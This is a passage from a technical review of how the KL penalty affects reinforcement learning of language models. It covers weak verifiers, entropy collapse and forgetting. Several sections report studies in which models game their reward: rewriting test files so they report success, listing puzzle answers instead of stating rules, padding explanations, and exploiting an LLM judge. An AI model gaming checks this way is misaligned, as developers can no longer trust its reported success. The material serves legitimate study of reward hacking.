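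so the more common response pulls further ahead until the policy stops failing. In the example above, a policy that has reached 99% accuracy this way writes the short solution about 92% of the time and the garbled one about 0.3%. That is less garbled text than the anchored optimum contains. Removing the anchor permits strange responses, but it doesn't by itself push the policy towards them.

Real networks share their parameters across prompts, which can change the outcome. A habit that passes on every problem is reinforced by all of them, while a good solution to one problem may be reinforced only by that problem. This may help explain a result in Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), *Right in the Right Way*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in competition programs, with a reward for passing the tests. The model learned to rewrite the programs from scratch, although its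 instructions were to correct the code without rewriting everything. The new programs often worked, but programmers reviewing a fix usually want a small change.

Damani and colleagues trained a second network to tell human fixes from the model's, and rewarded only fixes that passed the tests and looked human. The resulting changes were small, and accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with the tests alone. They found a KL penalty generally less effective. A stronger penalty kept the outputs more human-like but limited the gain in reward. So the anchor does favor some correct responses over others, but a developer who knows which ones are unwanted can do better by changing the reward.

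### Verifiers that accept the wrong thing

Step 2 of the argument is right that a program, unlike a learned reward model, applies its rule just as reliably to unfamiliar responses as to familiar ones. But the rule itself can still accept responses that the developer didn't want, and training can then make those responses more common.

Mathematics problems with known answers leave a policy little to exploit. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Countdown-Code* that matching the answer and solving the problem are nearly the same for such problems, "leaving no loophole to exploit". Gibberish earns nothing unless it ends with the right number, whereas a learned reward model may give it a high score even without the right answer. The main exception is a right answer reached by invalid reasoning, which an answer checker cannot detect.

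Programming tests leave more room for incorrect programs to pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes verifiers that run only the tests the model can see, or that accept printed output as evidence that a program is correct. Code that merely reproduces the expected outputs passes such checks.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) isolates the effect of a weak verifier with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle labels some trains eastbound and others westbound, and the model must state a rule that separates them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The weak verifier checks only that the rule labels those trains correctly, so a list that names every eastbound train also passes. A stricter verifier renames the trains before applying the rule, which makes the list fail but doesn't affect the red-car rule.

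The team trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B that differed only in which verifier gave the reward. In the run with the weak verifier, scores from both verifiers rose until about step 250. The weak verifier's score then kept rising while the strict verifier's leveled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. Training with the strict verifier produced almost no gap. Both runs followed the default Olmo 3 recipe, which has no KL penalty, and the team did not test whether adding one would have helped.

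Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 of these puzzles to finished models. Olmo 3 32B never used the shortcut. Its successor Olmo 3.1, trained with the same setup but more reinforcement learning, used it 13 times, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini used it more than 80 times at its highest reasoning setting. Altogether, the models used the shortcut 458 times on the harder half of the puzzles and 40 times on the easier half.

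In *Countdown-Code* the model can cheat more openly. It receives an arithmetic puzzle as two program files, one with the problem and one with the tests. It can edit both, and it earns the reward if the tests pass. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles.

The team then fine-tuned the six honest models on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these examples contained cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still almost never cheated after the fine-tuning, but by the end of reinforcement learning it cheated on 96% of the problems, nearly always by rewriting the test file so that it reported success. Llama 3.1 8B had the same fine-tuning but did not learn to cheat.

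*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports a more complete failure. When Microsoft's Phi-4-mini could write to the tests during training, it cheated 99.9% of the time, and its success rate on ordinary programming problems was only 1.2%.

A flaw in the verifier is not always harmful. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action. The policies covered only 124,416 situations, so the team could work out exactly which factors mattered in each and give every explanation a true score. They trained the model against seven deliberately degraded verifiers and tracked this score throughout.

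One degraded verifier checked only whether the factors in an explanation were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model padded its explanations with them, and its score from that verifier reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871. A verifier that could not distinguish closely related factors did not cause a similar drop in the true score. The first verifier did harm because it overrated padded explanations, and the model could easily add more padding.

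The effect of verifier errors also depends on the starting policy. In simulations from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the verifier initially accepted two thirds of responses. When half of those accepted responses were wrong, further training raised acceptance but lowered correctness. When only a tenth were wrong, both rose throughout training. An anchor keeps the policy near its starting point, so it might help when the starting policy rarely exploits the verifier.

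### What the penalty does about a faulty verifier

The verifier gives the same reward to an honest solution and a cheat that passes. With the anchor, the optimal policy therefore keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference policy for any positive β, as it does for any two correct responses. Li and colleagues describe this as the policy inheriting its cheating from the base model.

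This protection depends on how often the reference policy can solve the problem honestly. Suppose it cheats in 1% of its responses. If it solves a problem honestly 30% of the time, cheats make up about 3% of the accepted responses, and that share stays the same at the optimum. If it solves a harder problem honestly only once in 1,000 attempts, cheats make up 91%. The anchor therefore gives the least protection on the hardest problems, where Helff and colleagues found most of the shortcuts.

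An anchor of ordinary strength leaves a large incentive to cheat more if fine-tuning has already taught the reference policy to cheat occasionally, as it may have done in *Countdown-Code*. A policy that always cheats is only 4.6 nats from a reference that cheats once in a hundred responses. Even at β = 0.04, the KL penalty for that distance is 0.18, while passing earns a reward of 1.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty on a very small network that learned single-digit multiplication, for which they could compute the probability of every possible answer exactly. Their verifier accepted the right product and also certain wrong numbers, which made up about 13% of accepted answers at the start. In one condition, it accepted each wrong number on only one of the 64 problems. Training without a penalty then cut the wrong share of accepted answers to 2.5%, because the verifier rejected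 each of these numbers on the other problems, which lowered its probability on every problem.

In another condition, the same wrong number passed the verifier on all 64 problems. With a small learning rate, its share changed little on average, though runs varied widely. With a learning rate three times as large, its share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

A KL penalty pulls the wrong share back towards its starting value, which helps when training would otherwise amplify the error but hurts when training would remove it. Where each wrong number passed on just one problem, a penalty with β = 0.3 restored the original share and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Such a strong penalty also keeps some answers that the verifier rejects, so inherited errors explain only part of the drop in accuracy. The network had about 100,000 parameters and the team planted the errors,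 so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in a large model.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on language models in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In some runs, a program compared the final answer with the known one and also rewarded the right format. In others, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was given the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. The table gives true accuracy on test problems.

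| Training | 0.5B model, program | 1.5B model, program | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The results with the program support Liu, Chen and colleagues. The KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the unpenalized policies learned to exploit it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The penalty prevented that collapse. The figures for the larger model appear to come from single runs, so the direction of the gap between 1.9% and 55.5% is more reliable than its exact size.

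Gradient regularization did best in all four columns. It penalizes large gradients, which steers training away from policies whose reward would change sharply after a small change in parameters, and it uses no reference policy. So an anchor may not be the best choice even where it helps against a weak verifier.

The anchor can also change how a policy exploits the reward without preventing the exploitation. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies training without an answer key. The model answers each problem eight times, and responses that match the most common answer earn the reward. The model can therefore earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

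These runs included a KL penalty with β = 0.005. Accuracy improved at first and then collapsed, until the policy gave the same final answer to entire batches of different problems. The total KL divergence stayed low. Training with rewards based on the true answers remained stable.

Ye and colleagues trace this to how the penalty adds up over tokens. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the policy can earn it with the smallest penalty by changing only the answer tokens. Suppose the reference policy would end its reasoning with the answer "1" in 1% of responses. Making that answer certain adds 4.6 nats of divergence, which is a penalty of 0.023 in reward at β = 0.005. Making each of 1,000 reasoning tokens typically 5% more likely than under the reference adds about 49 nats, a penalty of 0.24. Consistent with this explanation, divergence on the answer tokens rose sharply during the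 collapse, while divergence on the reasoning tokens grew much more slowly.

The penalty thus helped keep the reasoning close to the reference policy's while the answer stopped depending on that reasoning. A person may find this harder to notice than gibberish. Ye and colleagues prevented the collapse by excluding the answer tokens from the update, so the policy could earn more reward only by changing its reasoning. Voting is a much weaker check than an answer key, so their result is not evidence against dropping the anchor in ordinary mathematics training. But it does show that a policy can exploit the reward while the KL divergence stays small, if the exploit takes only a few tokens.

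Defenders of the verifier argument can reply that developers should repair a faulty verifier instead of adding an anchor. Several results support this. The strict verifier in the train puzzles removed the shortcut entirely. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which caused the language model in the verifier to grade them incorrectly. Adding a style check stopped this behavior. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two language models as graders of answers to medical questions. With the weaker grader, performance on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, performance was still improving when training ended.

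The success of such repairs depends on which errors developers remove, not just how many. Li and colleagues compared two patches to their multiplication verifier that removed equally many wrong answers. One removed the wrong number that passed on every problem, and the other removed the wrong numbers that each passed on only one. True accuracy ended at 98.7% with the first patch and 90.9% with the second, and at a higher learning rate the gap was 38 points. The patched verifiers gave average scores of at least 97.3% in every case, so a developer watching only the reward would not have noticed the problem.

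## Entropy collapse and exploration

GRPO gets no learning signal from even a perfect verifier when all the sampled responses to a prompt earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. This becomes more common as the policy's outputs lose variety, which can happen early in training. People often conflate two claims about the KL penalty: that it restricts exploration, meaning the policy's chances of trying responses it does not already favor, and that removing it cures the loss of variety. There is some evidence that a penalty can hold a policy back, but almost none that removing it restores variety.

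### How entropy falls

Researchers usually measure variety by policy entropy, in nats per token:

H(π) = average, over tokens drawn from π, of −log π(token)

Entropy is zero when the next token is always certain. If the entropy is H, e^H is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy.

Suppose a policy begins its solution to a problem in one of four ways, with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The entropy of this choice is 1.28 nats, equivalent to 3.6 equally likely options. Training on other problems rewards the most common opening and shifts the probabilities to 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%. This reduces the entropy to 0.17 nats, equivalent to 1.2 equally likely options.

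If only the last opening solves this problem, the chance that a group of 16 responses contains a right answer falls from 81% before the shift to 15% after it. DAPO discards groups with no right answer and draws other prompts, which keeps the batch informative but doesn't help the policy solve the discarded prompts. If the recipe kept those groups, a KL penalty could slowly restore the reference policy's variety on them.

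Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out when entropy falls. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each choice, one training step changes the entropy by roughly

−η · Cov( log π, π · A )

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage, and the covariance runs over the policy's own choices. Entropy falls when likely choices have high advantages and rises when rare choices do. For example, two openings with probabilities of 80% and 20% have an entropy of 0.50 nats. If the common one works better and training moves the split to 90% and 10%, entropy drops to 0.33. If the rare one works better and the split moves to 70% and 30%, entropy rises to 0.61.

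When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and entropy kept falling. The covariance was higher on easier prompts, which makes sense because the response the model already favors on an easy problem is usually right.

### Clip-Higher

Yu and colleagues saw entropy collapse in their early PPO and GRPO runs, where the responses within some groups became nearly identical. In *DAPO*, they addressed this by changing the clipping range, a method they called Clip-Higher. They also dropped the KL penalty, but gave a separate reason for doing so.

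With the usual clipping range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops the update from raising it further. For a token at 90%, the limit is 108%, so clipping never restricts its growth. In Yu and colleagues' runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 20%, so clipping was slowing the growth of unlikely tokens but not likely ones.

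Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping range to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. A token with a probability of 1% can then reach 1.28% in one batch. If clipping were the only limit, the token would need 16 batches to reach 50%, instead of 22. Yu and colleagues did not widen the lower range because that would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. Entropy stayed higher with Clip-Higher, but the change added only two points on AIME 2024.

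Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested these choices on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. Raising the upper clipping range to 0.28 prevented collapse and increased entropy during training, while raising the lower range to 0.28 produced the worst collapse of all the settings they tried. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the clipping range affects entropy even when the rewards are random, so part of the change in entropy does not come from learning which answers are right.

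Clipping matters only when a recipe makes several updates on each batch, and the number of updates also has a large effect on entropy. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with no KL penalty (β = 0) and no entropy bonus. With two or four updates per batch, entropy fell to very low values within a few steps and test accuracy stopped improving consistently. With one update, entropy declined gradually and final accuracy was higher. Since none of these runs had a KL penalty, its absence alone did not determine whether entropy collapsed rapidly.

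### Collapse without an anchor

The broadest evidence that removing the KL penalty does not prevent entropy collapse comes from Cui and colleagues, who trained 11 base models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming with β = 0. Entropy fell sharply in every run and continued towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

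They found that one curve fitted the relationship between the benchmark score R and entropy:

R = b − a · exp(H)

Here a and b depend on the model and the training data. According to this formula, equal reductions in the effective number of options per token raise the score by equal amounts, until entropy reaches zero and the score reaches its ceiling of b − a. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point on average.

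The formula describes runs without entropy control, and Cui and colleagues caution that it may not be universal. Jin and colleagues tested whether accuracy can improve only if entropy falls. They added an entropy bonus, a reward for unpredictability, whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus.

Low entropy does not always mean that training has failed. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO algorithm drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 71.0% on the MATH500 benchmark. DAPO had the best score at that size, 77.2%. Ranking the tested algorithms by accuracy gave a different order from ranking them by entropy. A fall in entropy is therefore a reason to check whether learning has stalled, but maximizing entropy is a poor goal in itself.

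Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies that act only on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov excludes some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. The table's scores are averages across seven mathematics benchmarks and come from *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for verl, the open-source training library they used.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
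|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The formula in *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) shows that KL-Cov penalizes distance from the sampling policy, so it is not an anchor and is not evidence for keeping one. It only slows the changes that would reduce entropy most. A 2025 blog summary of *The Entropy Mechanism* reports that neither a penalty towards the reference policy nor an ordinary entropy bonus was effective in the same project.

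### What a small penalty can do

NVIDIA's experiments were more favorable to the anchor. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of training a small reasoning model: GRPO with β = 0, GRPO with β = 0.0001, Clip-Higher, and an entropy bonus that switches on when entropy falls below a target. With plain GRPO at β = 0, entropy dropped sharply early in training and stayed low. The other three methods reduced the collapse to some degree. The team judged the entropy bonus the most flexible but the hardest to tune, and combined Clip-Higher with the small KL penalty in its final recipe. The paper presents the comparison as curves and doesn't give numbers for the size of each effect.

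The definition of KL divergence shows how a penalty can preserve entropy. For whole responses, the penalized objective equals

average reward + β · (entropy of π) + β · (average of log ref(y))

The middle term is an entropy bonus, and the last term favors responses that are likely under the reference policy. Together they reward the policy for keeping the same alternatives as the reference, in the same proportions.

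Suppose the reference policy's right answers come from three methods in proportions of 50%, 30% and 20%. The penalized optimum keeps that split, which has an entropy of 1.03 nats. If the split is instead 99%, 0.5% and 0.5%, the optimum keeps that too, and the entropy is only 0.06 nats. An anchor therefore cannot add variety that the reference policy lacks, and the penalty can reduce the policy's entropy when the policy has become more varied than the reference. Replacing the reference with a policy that has already collapsed would also remove the anchor's protection against collapse.

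This optimum does little to explain NVIDIA's result, though. At β = 0.0001, abandoning the two less common methods in the 50-30-20 example lowers the reward by only 0.00007, which even a tiny difference in accuracy would outweigh.

The estimator may explain more, because NVIDIA used k3 in the loss, where its average gradient is that of the KL divergence with the arguments swapped. Suppose a token's probability has fallen from 20% under the reference to 0.1%, and one other token has gained the difference. The average push to restore the first token is then about 36 times as strong with k3 as with the correct gradient. This push comes in rare, large corrections when the policy samples the token, but it could help keep unlikely tokens from disappearing. If the policy never samples the token again, neither gradient restores it.

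An entropy bonus without an anchor has a different weakness. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, derive the optimum for an objective with both a KL penalty of strength β and an entropy bonus of strength α:

π(y) proportional to ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp( r(y)/(α+β) )

At β = 0 the reference policy disappears from the formula, so the bonus increases with any kind of variety, including random tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a response of 1,000 random tokens has an entropy of about 11,500 nats. At α = 0.001 the bonus is 11.5, far more than the reward of 1 for a right answer.

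He and colleagues saw training fail in this direction. With bonus coefficients of 0.0005 or more, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, while at 0.0001 entropy still fell towards zero. The same coefficient made entropy fall on one mathematics dataset and rise on another. Switching off the bonus above a target entropy made the bonus usable when training used only one or two updates per batch. A KL penalty is less prone to this failure because random tokens are also extremely unlikely under the reference policy.

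### New solutions or more frequent old ones

Researchers who study whether reinforcement learning finds new solutions usually compare pass@1, the chance that one response is right, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is right. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, it may only have made the model more likely to give solutions it could already produce. Lee and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Yue and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues as evidence of this sharpening. Cui and colleagues agree that there is a ceiling when entropy collapses, but attribute it to the loss of entropy rather than to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning.

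Lee and colleagues partly blame the anchor, because the optimal policy under the penalty keeps a rare solution rare relative to a common one. But both can become much more common than before. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a weak penalty allows every correct response to become nearly 1,000 times as likely. A solution that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts could then appear nearly once in a thousand.

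Training cannot reinforce a response it never samples, and this is the more basic obstacle. A solution with a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled appears in about one of every 62,500 groups of 16 responses, and removing the KL penalty does not change that. Removing it also does not favor rare solutions once they appear, since in Li, Pandey and Chen's simple case the gap between the more common correct response and the rarer one widens.

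Lee and colleagues tested the penalty on Qwen2.5-Math-7B after briefly fine-tuning the model to standardize its format. They used 2,000 training problems, updated only small sets of weights added to the model, and set β = 0.05 in runs with the penalty. The scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 70.8% |
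| GRPO with KL penalty | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 25.8% | 70.1% |
| GRPO with SAGE, best version | 28.4% | 72.9% |

Removing the penalty raised the reward during training but did not improve either average test score. Pass@256 was 1.3 points lower without the penalty, but this is weak evidence of harm because most of the gap comes from a 40-problem benchmark on which the two runs differed by about one problem. Still, pass@256 should have risen if the penalty had been the main barrier to new solutions.

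SAGE, short for Shaping Anchors for Guided Exploration, changes the anchor instead of removing it. It multiplies the reference policy by a guide function q before measuring the divergence. The optimum is then proportional to q(y) · ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), so a response with a high q gains on others that earn the same reward. In the best version, each token contributes a factor of

1 + 0.3 · max(0, H − 1.2)

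where H is the entropy of the policy's choice at that position. A position with an entropy of 2.2 nats contributes 1.3, and ten such positions multiply a response's weight by about 14.

This factor depends on how uncertain the position is, not on which token the policy then chooses. It therefore favors responses that pass through many uncertain positions, but not the rarer option at any one of them. Lee and colleagues also estimate the penalty with k3. If that estimate goes in the loss, as in ordinary GRPO, its average gradient over fresh samples is the usual pull towards the unmodified reference, multiplied by q. In practice, the best version of SAGE would then anchor the policy more strongly wherever it is uncertain.

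That interpretation fits the results. A stronger pull at those positions would preserve alternatives that ordinary training discards. A keyword search found proof by contradiction in 0.7% of correct solutions to AIME problems before reinforcement learning, 0.8% after GRPO and 3.3% after GRPO with SAGE. The model already used this approach, though rarely, and SAGE made it more common. Many of the gains are within the variation between random seeds, so larger runs would be needed to establish how much SAGE helps.

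### Base models and fine-tuned starting models

*Scaling Up RL* argues that the case for removing the KL penalty applies mainly to models that have only been pretrained. NVIDIA's team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on long reasoning, so the reference policy contained useful alternatives to preserve. The team still found that the penalty came to dominate the loss as training went on, so they periodically replaced the reference policy.

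He and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter model in the same DeepSeek series and reached the opposite conclusion about the penalty. They trained a first stage with β = 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint with either the same penalty or none. Keeping the penalty quickly pulled the policy back towards the original model, and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving significantly, while the run without the penalty did better.

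Both results can be right. He and colleagues used a KL coefficient ten times NVIDIA's, and both of their second-stage runs already had an entropy bonus with a target. The penalty therefore had little collapse left to prevent and mainly held the policy back. For a fine-tuned starting model, the evidence suggests that a very weak penalty is one possible remedy for collapse and that a stronger one can restrict learning. The penalty is not necessary, however, since He and colleagues reached 69.2% on AIME 2024 from the same 7-billion-parameter model with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, by making only one update per batch.

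The evidence supports training pretrained-only models without a KL anchor, but it does not support the idea that removing the anchor protects exploration. Entropy collapsed in all 11 models that Cui and colleagues trained without one. The remedies that worked on such models changed the clipping range or limited the updates to particular tokens. Developers can use either remedy with or without a reference policy.

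## Training with and without the penalty: stability, forgetting and drift

A model's accuracy on its training task can rise while it loses other abilities, or while its reasoning becomes harder for another model to follow. Several studies since 2025 trained the same model with and without a KL penalty and measured these side effects. Many used models that take images as well as text, and the studies' results conflict.

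### Early gains, decline and collapse

Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *APO*, trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct with GRPO on about 20,000 questions, with and without the KL penalty. Without the penalty, accuracy on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures, rose faster and was higher for most of training, but it later began to fall while the penalized run was still improving. The penalized run also did better on general benchmarks. Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting as the policy moved further from the reference.

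They then tried a penalty that relaxes on hard problems. For a correct response, β is multiplied by

1 − exp( 2.718 · (d − 1) )

where d is the share of wrong responses in the group. If seven of eight responses are right, each right one keeps 91% of the penalty. If only one is right, it keeps 29%.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 35.0% |
| GRPO without penalty | 64.1% | 38.9% |
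| GRPO with fixed penalty | 60.5% | 37.5% |
| GRPO with adaptive penalty | 66.1% | 40.1% |

The adaptive run's 66.1% is its peak accuracy, so the table probably compares each run's best checkpoint and leaves out the later decline. Hong and colleagues do not list β among their training settings, so the fixed penalty may have been too strong. A rule that relaxed the penalty more on problems of medium difficulty peaked at 63.5%, which suggests where the penalty applies matters as well as its average strength.

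They also report that training was less stable without the penalty, measuring instability as the standard deviation of accuracy during training divided by mean accuracy. A run that improves quickly also counts as unstable on this measure, so the decline itself is better evidence.

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) saw a more sudden failure in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, where they trained Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos of rooms, updating only small sets of added weights. Training collapsed easily without the penalty (β = 0), but setting β to 0.0001 prevented the collapse. With that penalty, the 2-billion-parameter model improved from 23.3% to 35.4% on a spatial benchmark.

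The evidence for the collapse is two curves showing the reward for using the required answer format. Liao and colleagues report no benchmark score for a run without the KL penalty, and their best model was trained with a plain prompt and no format reward. They suggest the problem may be specific to spatial tasks.

It is surprising that such a small coefficient had any effect, since at β = 0.0001 a distance of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.01. The large corrections that k3 makes for tokens that have almost disappeared may explain it, as in NVIDIA's runs with the same coefficient. If a format tag has become 10,000 times less likely than under the reference, the correction is about 1 whenever the policy samples it, as strong as a typical advantage.

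Developers do not always accept a lower reward in exchange for stability. Lambert describes TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, in which a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe uses β = 0. Instability was absent when tasks took fewer than five turns and increased when they took more than ten. The team traced it to drift from the sampling policy, which a penalty towards the starting model addresses indirectly at best.

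### Whether the original model can follow the reasoning

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested what the penalty preserves in a model's reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then checked how well a frozen copy from before training (the "junior") could work with the trained model (the "senior").

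In their handoff test, the two models write a solution together, switching at every blank line, which roughly marks the end of a reasoning step. Handoff accuracy is the chance that at least one of four joint solutions is right. Dividing it by the senior model's accuracy when it works alone gives the share of its ability that remains after the handoffs.

The legibility test measures how well the junior predicts the senior's solution. The junior reads the solution from left to right and assigns a probability to each token. The score is the average negative log of these probabilities, so a lower score means a more legible solution. A score of 0.129 nats means the junior typically gave each token a probability of about 88%.

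| Training | Senior alone | With handoffs | Share retained | Junior's surprise, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, best checkpoint (step 200) | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| No penalty, step 120 | 53.1% | 50.6% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| β = 0.001 | 55.2% | 52.1% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| β = 0.1 | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

At β = 0.001 the penalty barely changed any of these measures. At β = 0.1 the senior's accuracy when working alone fell by 5.4 points, and handoff accuracy also fell. The share retained rose to 98.0% only because the weaker senior had less accuracy to lose. The accuracies have standard errors of about two points, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

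The strong penalty made the reasoning more predictable to the junior. But the unpenalized run was just as predictable at step 120 and about three points more accurate than the penalized model, so stopping early would have achieved the same legibility with less loss of accuracy.

The smaller penalty was weak because Jiao and colleagues used k3 in the loss, where the pull on a token that has become more likely never exceeds β. At β = 0.001, this limit is tiny compared with advantages of around 1. At β = 0.1, it is still smaller than most advantages, but advantages average to zero within a group. If a habit appears equally often in right and wrong responses, the pushes from the reward cancel out while the penalty keeps acting.

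Jiao and colleagues propose tandem training, which uses the frozen copy as a partner instead of a reference for a penalty. During training, a coin toss decides which of the two models writes each word. The verifier scores the joint solution, and only the trained model's tokens contribute to the update. The trained model therefore gets a higher reward when the frozen copy can continue from what it wrote. With this method, the trained model kept nearly all of its accuracy under handoffs, although generating text with two models took about twice as long.

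Neither test shows that a person could follow the reasoning. The junior may predict a token without understanding the argument, and a joint solution can succeed because the junior corrects or repeats the senior's work.

### What slows drift at β = 0

Most runs without the penalty do not collapse, partly because other features of the training limit how fast the policy changes. The best known is clipping, but it limits change only within a batch, and only when that batch is reused for several updates.

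The learning rate matters more. Jiao and colleagues used 10⁻⁶, a common value. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate in each update. Over their 200 steps of two updates each, a parameter could therefore move by about 0.0004 only if every update pushed it in the same direction.

Rounding can shrink these changes further. Many training runs store parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with low precision. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.000001 is lost to rounding. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) traced the sparse weight changes seen in reinforcement learning to this effect. Training in a more precise format removed the sparsity and left performance the same.

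Training on fresh samples also keeps changes gradual, because new behavior has to develop from something the policy already does at least occasionally. Once the policy solves nearly all the training problems, few groups of samples still provide a learning signal, and the policy almost stops changing. Harder problems would make it start changing again.

Many published runs are also short, at a few hundred steps. These mechanisms limit how far the policy moves per update or how long it keeps moving, but none of them compares the policy with its starting point, so the total distance has no cap if a developer trains for ten times as long. A KL penalty is not a hard cap either, but its pull depends on how far the policy has already moved.

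### Measured distance from the starting model

Lambert shows how far the policy moved in a public run that trained the OLMo-2-7B base model directly with GRPO at β = 0. Over about a million sampled responses, the reward climbed while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated without growing steadily. Lambert considers this pattern healthy. However, nothing in the objective would have pulled the policy back if the divergence had started to grow again.

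Developers can still log this distance in a run with no penalty if they keep a copy of the starting model. Lambert's example code sums the plain log-ratio over the tokens of each sampled response. The average of these sums over many responses estimates the KL divergence for whole responses. The estimate covers only the prompts used for sampling, so it can miss changes on other kinds of prompt.

Jiao and colleagues report a similar comparison. On the unpenalized senior's own solutions, the average surprise was 0.129 nats per token for the junior and 0.064 for the senior, a difference of 0.066 before rounding. This means the senior typically assigned its own tokens about 7% more probability than the original model did. With tandem training, the difference was 0.030.

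At 0.066 nats per token, the trained policy is 66 nats from the starting model over a 1,000-token solution, about three times as far as the gibberish-only policy in the earlier example. Even a short run at a small learning rate can therefore move the policy well past the distance at which a penalty on whole responses could rule out strange text. The 0.066 figure only approximates the KL divergence, because Jiao and colleagues sampled with settings that favor likely tokens.

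### RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting point even without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robotics model to pick up a can. For each task, they compared GRPO at β = 0 with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming.

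They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, especially in mathematics.

To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a network small enough to train fully many times. They trained it to label a picture of a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so "2" and "8" were both correct for a picture of a 4. Before this training, the network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by its accuracy on those pictures.

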